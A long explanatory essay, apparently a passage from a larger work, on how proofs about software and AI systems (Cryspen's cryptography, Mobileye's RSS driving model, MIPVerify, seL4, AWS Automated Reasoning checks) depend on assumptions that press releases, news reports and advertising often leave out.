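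In March the firm turned to Cryspen's software for TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) lists five more bugs. The most telling is in Bertie, a TLS program that researchers had used for verification work on the handshake's cryptography. Bertie never checks whether a website's certificate is genuine, so an impostor can present one it made itself. As with WPA2, a proof about the handshake doesn't protect users if the program omits a step the proof doesn't cover.

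In the same post, Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account, called its disclosures irresponsible and then adopted the fixes without credit. This is one side's account. In its published policy, Cryspen asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and says it will close proposals that don't comply. It also promises a public advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026. Symbolic Software had complained that Cryspen fixed Valsorda's bug without announcing it, so on this point Cryspen moved towards what Symbolic Software wanted.

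Some of the critic's later evidence favours the vendor. In March, Symbolic Software (2026) published results from running its own 78 ML-KEM tests on a range of libraries. libcrux passed 54 and failed none, and the other 24 didn't run.

In April, Kobeissi (2026) turned from the library to hax, the tool that translates it. *Verification Facade* distinguishes verification theatre, where someone claims a verification that nobody carried out, from a verification facade, where a computer does check a proof but the proof covers less than it seems to. To demonstrate the second problem, Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs that hax translates without a warning, even though the proofs miss something important for security.

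One program shows how an assumption can undo a proof. It is supposed to clear a bit of a secret key but sets it instead. The next line tells the proof checker to assume that the bit is clear. The checker can also work out that the bit is set, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every later claim about that function passes. Another program, an encryption routine, correctly rotates strings of bits by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. But the F* library doesn't define rotation, so the checker would also have accepted 15, 11, 7 and 6.

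Kobeissi built these demonstrations himself and did not find the faults in libcrux. The first works only if a developer writes a false assumption. Two of the five programs also failed when he ran the full proof check, for what he says were unrelated technical reasons. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* concedes that for simple functions with precise specifications, hax "verifies what it claims to verify". Bhargavan had written something close to this in February about the modules with completed proofs.

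In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal's software down to the machine code. They report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked, and about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Reviewers can look for further wrong constants in those 26,000 lines.

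## What was proved about the safety of self-driving cars?

In 2017, Mobileye, a company that makes cameras and software for driver assistance, published a mathematical model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its designers proved that a car following the model's rules will not run into the car ahead, as long as both cars stay within stated limits. The general press soon reported the result, often without mentioning the limits.

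In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted an alternative to measuring safety by miles driven. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours of driving, and argued that people would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A proof about the car's decisions requires no test driving, but it covers only those decisions.

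### Five rules and a following distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid every accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the car behind must keep at least this distance:

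*d* = max(0, *v*r·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² + (*v*r + ρ·*a*)²/(2·*b*min) − *v*f²/(2·*b*max))

- *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- *b*min is the weakest braking that the rear car may then use.
- *b*max is the hardest braking that the model allows for in the front car.

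The terms before the minus sign add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking to a stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.25 m while it responds, reaches 31 m/s, and needs another 120.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 m. The required gap is therefore 79.1 m.

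RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small, which it calls the proper response. For ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. It must then brake at *b*min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is too small. The proof is an induction:

1. The rear car starts moving only when the gap is safe.
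2. As long as the gap stays safe, the cars can't collide, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. If the gap does become unsafe, it equals *d* at that moment. A car that makes the proper response from distance *d* stops in time, even if the front car brakes at *b*max all the way.
4. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the argument begins again.

The conclusion therefore holds for a trip of any length, as do the results that Teuber and colleagues derived from control envelopes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the argument to roads with several lanes of the same shape. If every car on such a road always makes the proper response, there are no collisions.

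Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later used a theorem prover in *Slow Down, Move Over* to show that the rules prevent collisions between two cars in one lane, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that a smaller gap than the rules require would allow a crash. They left sideways movement to future work and described their result as correctness "in a model of physics", which leaves out tyre friction.

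### When the limits don't hold

If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 119.2 m. At 79.1 m, the car doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the proof's conclusion no longer follows. In the worst case, the rear car is still travelling at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) when it reaches the stationary car in front.

The proof also assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *b*max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that if it does, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², they collide at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

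A larger *b*max covers more cases but requires longer gaps between vehicles. In the extreme case, a car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 135.4 m. The designers thought this would make normal traffic impossible, so they asked regulators to choose the values. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) quotes one rule that sets such a value, under which automated lane-keeping systems may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

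### Not to blame, or not in a collision?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for an RSS car that would never be part of the *cause* of an accident. They did not claim that it would never be in one. In the October 2018 revision of their paper, they call that idea "Utopia" and rule it out for any road shared with human drivers. A car boxed in by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

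In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car causes a collision if it failed to respond properly. If both cars respond properly, they don't collide, so at least one car is to blame for any collision. The claim that an RSS car never causes an accident therefore combines a theorem about motion with a definition of blame.

The definition can give odd results. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a child. Once the gap is unsafe, RSS forbids the front car from braking harder than *b*max, which is 8 m/s² in the example. The rear car hits it at 34 km/h, and the front car is responsible. The fifth rule requires the rear car to brake harder than 4 m/s² if it can, but if it can't, it has done everything RSS requires.

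In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a logician's introduction to RSS, Hasuo (2022) says it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents. Hasuo also points out that the rules about responsibility are informal, so the argument that a car's behaviour satisfies them is not a theorem in the strict sense. RSS is commercially attractive, Hasuo explains, because a clear boundary of responsibility would spare manufacturers unexpected liabilities.

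The Register objected in *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) that self-driving cars could have more accidents than human drivers and still count as safe, as long as they did not "cause" them by the designers' definition. The designers had at least published that definition, so anyone could dispute it.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the designers of RSS, had already answered such criticism. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) denied that RSS was meant to protect manufacturers from liability and wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". If another car has run a red light and blocks a junction, a self-driving car with a green light must not hit it. Shashua added that Mobileye had compared RSS with 37 crash scenarios, which cover 99.4% of about six million American crashes,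 and had found none where blame under RSS conflicted with common sense. The comparison tested the definition of blame, but didn't show how many of the crashes RSS would have prevented. Shashua also believed that well-engineered cars could cause a thousand times fewer collisions than human drivers, but this was a forecast and not part of the theorem.

### From a formula to "Intel proves"

Intel presented RSS to the press on 17 October 2017 under the title "Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles". In the text, Intel made the narrower claim that the car would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed", and quoted Shashua as saying that self-driving cars can't avoid accidents due to actions beyond their control.

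But Intel also promised a "Safe State" in which the car cannot cause an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles". In the RSS sense of "cause", this is true almost by definition. Readers who take the word in its everyday sense will conclude that hard braking by the car ahead can't lead to a crash, though the designers themselves said it can. Intel is responsible for leaving the limits on braking and the need for correct sensing out of the release.

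Thirteen days later, FutureFive, a technology site in New Zealand, printed most of the release almost word for word under a false headline, *Intel proves that autonomous vehicles are safe* (2017). Intel had offered a way to prove something but had not proved any vehicle safe. FutureFive made the mistake, though Intel's title had made it an easy one to make.

Other outlets reported the proof more accurately. The Drive's *Intel Wants to Use Math to Prove Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* presented it as a goal. Baumer and Saddan (2017), in *Intel Unveils Model for Safe Driverless Cars*, described a plan for a vehicle "that won't cause accidents", which keeps the word "cause" but omits the conditions. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* was the most accurate of these reports. It said that the model might not prevent all collisions and quoted a claim about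 the planning module alone.

Mobileye has sometimes stated the condition well. Its paper *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, offers mathematical guarantees "when all agents comply with RSS". The paper's figure of roughly 99% fewer front-to-rear crashes is an estimate based on existing sensors and was not proved.

Mobileye was less careful in its blog post *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023). It wrote that it believes any self-driving car following the five rules "will never cause an accident", and that the framework lets the car deal with any situation, including ones nobody can predict. "We believe" softens the claim, and Mobileye invited outsiders to look for counterexamples. But the post doesn't explain the special meaning of "cause" or mention that the guarantee depends on correct sensing.

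Readers have overstated the result further. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a demonstration that the car's planning decisions "will never lead to a dangerous situation", an error that is the paper's and not Mobileye's. The theorem is about collisions, whereas RSS calls a situation dangerous whenever the gap is too small, and it includes a proper response because such situations do arise.

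One writer corrected a similar mistake in public. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* at first stated that if all cars obeyed the rules, they would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians don't follow RSS. The writer changed "have" to "cause", listed more conditions, and added the bracketed words to the title after a suggestion by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. The commenter was also wrong to say that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians, since the designers' paper sets rules for what drivers and pedestrians may reasonably expect of each other.

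### Friction, slopes and ice

The most detailed technical criticism is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which examines what a car needs to know before it can use the formula. Intel, where Jack Weast worked, paid for the research, which exposed the limits of the company's own model.

Some of the difficulties concern the road. A downhill slope weakens braking, and a bend uses some of the grip the tyres need for stopping. On a 10% slope, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of braking, so brakes that deliver 4 m/s² on the flat deliver about 3. If the front car's braking falls by the same amount, the gap in the example has to grow from 79 m to about 111 m. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, with one braking on a cleared track through snow while the other slides on ice just beside it.

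Shashua wrote in 2017 that machines "always know their reaction time and braking power". Koopman and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Brakes weaken when they overheat or get wet from a puddle, and cold or worn tyres grip less. Sensors are also imperfect, so there is always some chance that a run of bad readings leads to a crash.

The researchers calculated the required gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. These are some of their results, with braking measured in *g*, which is about 9.8 m/s²:

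| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 *g* or more | up to 0.3 *g* | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 695.3 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 *g* | 1 *g* or more | 727.2 m |

A car that always allowed for the worst case would stay more than 700 m behind the car in front, even on a dry summer day. Following at a shorter distance relies on a judgment about the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that the values might differ on wet or icy roads, but the car still has to identify correctly which kind of road it is on.

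Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow classes, such as flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. The car then estimates which class applies. They acknowledge that uncertainty remains. The approach confines it to the car's estimate of the class, so the proof covers driving within a class and other evidence has to show that the car picked the right one.

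Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though it would have stopped further back. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s². The formula gives a required gap of zero, but with ρ and *a* as before, the rear car needs about 1.9 m. This case falls outside the original proof, which assumes that *b*min is smaller than *b*max. That assumption appears in the middle of the proof and not in the statement of the result, so an engineer who copies only the formula could easily miss it. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected formula and confirmed the original one for common situations.

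### A car that the sensors miss

All of these calculations start from positions and speeds the car has measured. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee even the first rule if the car's sensors miss the vehicle ahead. The designers of RSS accepted this from the start and limited their guarantee to planning.

Mobileye makes the same division in the current description of its safety methodology. Its goal for planning is "zero events", because RSS guarantees that the car never causes an accident. It treats perception as failing at a measurable rate, and reduces that rate by using two separate subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Mobileye explains that the chance of both missing an object is the product of each one's chance of missing it.

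This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If each subsystem misses one object in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will miss the same object once in 100 million. But if heavy snow hides even one object in a million from both, joint failures become about a hundred times as frequent. No theorem in RSS rules this out, so engineers have to use data to check whether the failures are independent.

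The designers no longer rest their case for safety on the theorem alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the whole system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. It also requires the system to eliminate unreasonable risk, and the company to be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement is statistical, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had called it naive in 2017 to establish safety by accumulating miles.

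### What became of RSS

In December 2019, Intel announced in *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) would develop a standard, IEEE 2846. Weast would chair the working group, and Intel would contribute RSS as a starting point. Intel wrote that the standard would establish a formally verifiable model for a car's decisions and include tools for testing whether a car conforms to it.

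IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider when they build a safety model, such as how hard a car in front might brake (IEEE, 2022). It does not make RSS or any other model compulsory. On its web page, IEEE's working group places errors of perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and warns that it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". A company that follows IEEE 2846 therefore can't cite it as proof that its cars are safe.

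IEEE 2846 is still in force. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the working group published a guide to applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment in May 2026 that adds scenarios and kinds of road user. The interim chair has a Waymo address. The eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but neither Intel nor Mobileye. Mobileye's page on the model, *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* (RSS), still lists IEEE 2846 as "forthcoming". It also lists a Chinese industry alliance's 2019 standard, which does use RSS as its basis.

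Researchers now often use RSS as a benchmark when testing other systems. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates near-accidents for simulated cars, calls RSS widely adopted but loosens its distance requirements because they are too cautious for finding situations at the limit of what a car can handle. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS to cross-check another model's conclusions about who could have avoided a crash. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that leave some of their computing to remote machines. It describes situations as "RSS-safe" or "RSS-dangerous" so that readers don't mistake the model's classification for a claim about actual safety on the road.

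## How do press offices, news reports and advertising drop the conditions?

Intel's press release on RSS left out the limits on braking, and so did many of the reports that followed. Conditions can also disappear in a headline, on a site that rewrites someone else's story, or in an advertisement. One result about handwritten digits passed from a paper to a press office and then to two websites, and comparing the versions shows which one dropped each condition.

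### One result in four versions

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced MIPVerify, the verifier whose certificates Jia and Rinard later broke with rounding errors. MIPVerify represents the network and the permitted changes to the image as linear inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that could be either on or off. A solver then either finds an altered image that the network misclassifies or proves that none exists. The network in the main result has 4,804 units, but on average only about 121 of them can switch within the permitted range, so checking an image takes about 3.5 seconds.

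Tjeng and colleagues let each pixel become lighter or darker by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 4.38% of the 10,000 test images, the verifier found an image within this limit that the network misclassifies. It proved that no such image exists for the other 95.62%. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of the test images that the network misclassifies without any alteration, so changes in brightness account for the remaining 2.49%.

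These figures depend heavily on the limit and the network. This network was trained for exactly this kind of change. For networks of the same design trained for larger changes, the share of pictures with a counterexample was 10.68% at a limit of 0.2, 25.79% at 0.3 and 48.98% at 0.4. The largest network in the paper has 107,496 units and classifies small colour pictures, but it got 73% of the unaltered pictures wrong. Tjeng and colleagues wrote that somebody still has to define which alterations leave a picture looking the same to a person.

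The researchers presented the work at a conference in 2019, and MIT's press office announced it under the headline *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough for the real world*. The verifier can't establish this, because it only measures how robust a network is to one kind of change to one set of images, and people have to decide how much robustness is enough. Near the top, the article describes a sticker on a stop sign that could fool a driverless car. A black-and-white sticker can change pixels by much more than 0.1, so the proofs about digits would not cover a change like that.

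The rest of the article is more careful. MIT News mentions the digits, gives the share with a counterexample as "around 4 percent", and quotes Tjeng on guaranteeing that no counterexample exists "for that input". It says that every pixel may change "by up to some set value", but never gives the value. It also describes the guarantee as covering all altered images that "still appear similar to the original". A digit tilted by a few degrees still looks similar, but the proofs don't cover it. The article also says the method is "three orders of magnitude" faster than the best earlier method, while the paper says "two to three orders of magnitude".

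The World Economic Forum republished the MIT press office's text, credited to Rob Matheson, under the headline *This new method allows us to detect when machines make mistakes*. The body is unchanged, so it keeps the conditions that the press office kept. The headline seems to come from MIT's subheading, which was about neural networks making "mistakes they shouldn't". Without the subheading's qualifications, the headline is wrong, because the verifier needs the correct label, which nobody has for a network in use.

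Trusted Reviews, a consumer technology site, rewrote the story to be about finding out which machine-learning technology "is the smartest". It left out the digits, the percentage and the limit on brightness. It also left out most of the proof, describing the method as throwing harder and harder images at a network "until it breaks", which would only be a test.

| | Tjeng and colleagues | MIT News and the World Economic Forum | Trusted Reviews |
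|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits and small colour pictures | Handwritten digits | Missing |
| Permitted change | Up to 0.1 in every pixel | "Up to some set value" in every pixel | "Minor changes", such as a few darker or lighter pixels |
| Share with a counterexample | 4.38% | "Around 4 percent" | Missing |
| Share wrong without any change | 1.89% | Missing | Missing |
| Training against the same change | Stated | Missing | Missing |
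| Guarantee covers one image at a time | Stated | Stated | Only in a quotation from Tjeng |

The researchers stated every condition. The press office introduced the phrase "the real world" and left out the size of the change, and the World Economic Forum is responsible for its own headline. Trusted Reviews dropped conditions that were in the press release, so a better release might not have prevented this. The outlet did hedge its forecast of safer cars and better facial recognition with "in theory".

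### seL4 and the word "unhackable"

An operating system's kernel controls memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a very small kernel, and its developers in Sydney proved that its C code follows a written specification. In the abstract of their article *seL4*, they state this result and, in the next sentence, their assumption that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Later proofs cover access control, information flow between programs and, on some processors, the translation from C into machine code.

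The first proof rules out many common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, but it does not show that the specification is secure. Klein, Murray and colleagues warn in *Provable Security* that "language becomes confusing" here, because people hear that the kernel "is now verified" and assume that it will never do anything unwanted. But when the researchers prepared to prove that the verified kernel controls access correctly, they found two real security violations in its specification. One allowed a program with read-only access to a thread to gain read-write access. The developers had paid less attention to enforcing these permissions because they had stopped designing systems that used them. They simplified the design to remove both problems.

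The project publishes its assumptions in plain language on a page called *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct starting state.
- The hardware, including its caches, works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
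- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could leak.

The project writes of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers information one program could leave for another in the kernel's storage, but not information a program could work out by measuring time. The project also warns on the same page that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

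Murray and van Oorschot describe one such warning that came true. In late 2012 the team finished a proof about information flow that had taken 3.5 person-years. They noted in their paper that the proof could miss a leak through some part of a processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month Anna Lyons had found one on the type of processor for which they had verified the kernel. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of the processor's state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably have used that state to signal to another.

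Much of the press coverage was less cautious. Linux Pro Magazine's *Drone Brain Goes Open Source* describes seL4 as the answer to a need for a kernel "completely and verifiably free from the possibility of attack". The Register introduced it as "mathematically proven to be bug free*", with an asterisk. Linux.com reprinted that introduction in *DARPA-Derived Secure Microkernel Goes Open Source* and kept the asterisk, but its page has no corresponding note.

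WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code* describes key parts of a helicopter drone's software as "unhackable with existing technology". The drone came from a research programme run by DARPA, the American defence agency that also paid for work on seL4. The story's evidence is that a team of hackers failed to take over the drone despite having six weeks and unusually generous access. The test is impressive, but it doesn't show that another team, or the same team with more time, would also fail.

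The seL4 project has not always been as careful in its announcements as in its list of assumptions. In August 2021 DARPA took a drone running seL4 to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), a leading seL4 developer, announced on the project's mailing list that "predictably" seL4's verified security had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". "Predictably" suggests that the proofs guaranteed the outcome, but they cover only the kernel, under its assumptions, and not the rest of the drone.

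Murray and van Oorschot reported that on 19 February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mention seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof", "bug free" or "zero bugs". The second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page on which the project explained that the proofs do not guarantee this.

The count shows that the pairing was easy to find, but not how many pages made the claim. A search engine counts pages that deny it too. Null Byte's *Is an Unhackable Kernel Really Possible?* (2015) repeats a New Scientist story about an unhackable kernel but objects that "nothing is really unhackable". Each repost counts as another page, as with Linux.com's copy of The Register's introduction. A page can also match the search by mentioning seL4 in one paragraph and calling something else "bug free" in another. Google's totals are rough estimates, and nobody can turn 8,300 into a rate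 without knowing the total number of pages about seL4. The individual stories are better evidence because a reader can see who wrote what.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's written rules, such as a bank's conditions for a mortgage. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. It used nearly the same words in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

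The tool's developers explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues:

1. A language model translates the customer's document into logical rules, which an expert can review and correct.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
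3. A solver compares the three translations. By default, the tool refuses to give a verdict unless all three agree.
4. The solver tries to prove the conclusion from the premises and the rules. The tool reports "valid" only if the proof succeeds.

The proof covers only the translated rules and the translated answer. Whether they mean the same as the document and the chatbot's words depends on the language models and on any expert who has reviewed the rules.

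The logic can catch mistakes that are hard to see. In one of the developers' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says it isn't. With the normal discount for pensioners, the visit costs $35.75. But the park also sells credit at a discount, and using it brings the total down to $35.34, even though it reduces the pensioner's discount. The developers asked two language models to check the reply, and both approved it. The solver found the cheaper option and reported that the reply doesn't follow from the rules.

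AWS's announcements don't explain what the 99% is a percentage of. The figure most likely refers to a measure that An and colleagues call "soundness", which exceeds 99% in their main experiment. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released the first version of the paper in November 2025, three months after the announcement, so the connection is an inference.

The developers tested the tool on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents and ran each test three times, for 1,689 decisions. The tool approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. It withheld approval from 548 wrong answers and 962 correct ones. From these counts one can calculate several percentages:

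| What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions that were not wrong approvals ("soundness") | 99.4% |
| Approved answers that were correct | 94.4% |
| Decisions that were right | 42.4% |
| Correct answers that the tool approved | 14.9% |

If the 99% is this "soundness", then "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of it. The tool recognised about one in seven correct answers, while most readers would expect a tool with that accuracy to recognise nearly all of them. A tool that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. About one approval in 18 was wrong, though readers might also take the figure to mean that 99% of approved answers are correct.

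An and colleagues define their measure, acknowledge that a tool can score better on it by withholding approval, and print the other percentages next to it. They also give a sensible reason for preferring it. A company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions a day wants to know how often customers will get a wrong answer that the tool has approved, and it can send the unapproved answers to a person. SelfCheckGPT, a rival that relies on language models alone, made the right decision 83.8% of the time but approved 118 wrong answers. The tool that approved 10 may well be the better choice for a bank.

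Their use of the word "soundness" is still unfortunate. Soundness is not normally expressed as a percentage, because a sound verifier never approves a wrong answer. The solver may well be sound in that sense while the whole tool still approves wrong answers, because the solver can prove a mistranslated answer from mistranslated rules.

AWS contrasts its "mathematical guarantees" with "probabilistic testing", but the paper's only 99% figure comes from testing a sample. The developers produced many of the wrong answers in that sample mechanically, for example by removing a condition from a correct answer, and they warn that real chatbots may make different errors. On an airline's refund policy, the tool's soundness without expert review was 96.8%. Several hours of review raised soundness to 100% and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. However, this test had only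 62 questions, and the reviewers had seen some of them while revising the rules.

Amazon's technical writers are open about the difficulty of translation. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* ranks it first among the problems and says work on them will continue "for years to come". In its example, an employee asks about a benefit that requires a contract for at least 20% of full time, and says they spend 20% of their time at work. That could describe the contract or the time the employee actually worked that year. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), mentions that customers can set a confidence threshold for translations, but puts the 99% figure in the headline.

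The airline's policy states near the beginning that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section makes exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to let on board. The translation turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so the rules contradicted each other, and the tool rejected a correct answer about such a passenger as impossible. This mistake was harmless because the tool withheld approval, but a missing exception in another rule could lead it to approve a wrong answer.

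In the interview *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (Werner, 2026), Cook, an Amazon vice president and a co-author of the paper, says that the tool lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs" and repeats the 99% figure. Later in the same interview, he names getting the translation into logic right as one of the field's biggest challenges.

AWS headlined the preview version *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, but changed "prevent" to "minimize" at the launch. Cloud Wars, a technology commentary site, dropped AWS's "up to" and reported that the checks "provide 99% verification accuracy". ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* included an outside expert, Peter van der Putten of Leiden University, who said that the checks would not solve the problem of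 hallucinations.

### Where exaggeration enters

The best measurements of where exaggeration enters come from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. About a third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. Of the releases about animal research, 36% claimed more for humans than the paper supported. When a release exaggerated in this way, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not.

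The study could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because journalists might have overstated the same exciting results on their own. Rachel Adams and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They edited some releases so that the claims matched the evidence, and added an explicit caution about cause and effect to others. Releases assigned to the first change got news coverage as often as the rest, about 55% of the time.

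The trial's evidence on whether careful releases lead to careful news is less clear. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had assigned a release edited claims, and 52% when they had not. But press offices did not always use the edits. When releases had careful claims, 60% of news headlines were careful too, compared with 32% when they did not. This second comparison is not randomized, so the press offices that accepted the edits may have differed in other ways.

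These percentages can't be assumed to apply to news about verification, because health reporters have their own habits and overstating cause and effect differs from dropping an assumption. The closest parallel is probably between applying a result in mice to patients and applying a result on digits to driverless cars. If the finding about coverage carries over, MIT's press office could have mentioned the digits in its headline without losing readers, and the usual excuse for omitting such conditions would not hold.

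Research on AI coverage gives some reason to look at companies as well as universities. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined eight months of articles about AI in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. They did not measure exaggeration, but if so much coverage starts with a company's announcement, readers are unlikely to learn about the conditions the company leaves out.

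### "Certified", "provable" and "guarantee"

Press offices can mislead readers even when they repeat a paper's technical terms accurately, because some of those terms mean something stronger in everyday English. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises researchers for naming parts of programs with words such as "curiosity" or "fear", whose everyday meanings imply claims that nobody has argued for. Verification terms mislead in much the same way, although most of them are older than machine learning.

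As with the drug-dosing network, "certified" suggests approval by an independent body, but the people who trained a network often produce its certificates themselves. IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world* mixes these two meanings. It argues that AI needs the same process as cars, with collision tests, safety certification and warranties, and then describes IBM's own work on certifying "the level of attack-proof robustness". That work covers changes including small alterations to images, shifts in colour and rotations, but a reader who has just read about collision tests could easily expect it to cover more.

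A guarantee usually means that somebody will put things right if a product fails, but a theorem comes with no such promise. Even specialists use the word in two ways. Murray and van Oorschot point to a paper on seL4 that offers "guarantees on information flow" but also calls its result "not an iron-clad" statement about security. Both are correct if the guarantee is about the model and the warning is about the machine, but readers have to know that difference already. Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy, which people tend not to read until after an accident.

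"Provable" has a similar problem. In its technical sense it means derivable from a set of assumptions, but in advertising it suggests that doubt is no longer reasonable. AWS's phrase "provable assurance" pairs it with a word for how confident people feel. Murray and van Oorschot ask when anyone last described a bridge as "proved" safe, although engineers use mathematics to design bridges too. They also note that people rarely speak of guarantees when they test software with many random inputs, even though such testing, like a proof, supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions.

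Researchers could avoid some of this by writing "proved for this input and this distance" instead of "certified", though this makes the sentence longer. Sellers have less reason to change. Murray and van Oorschot write that "no one loses their job for buying a formally verified product". They observe that a company can use verification to set its product apart, and a buyer can point to it as good practice if something goes wrong, whether or not either of them believes in the guarantee.

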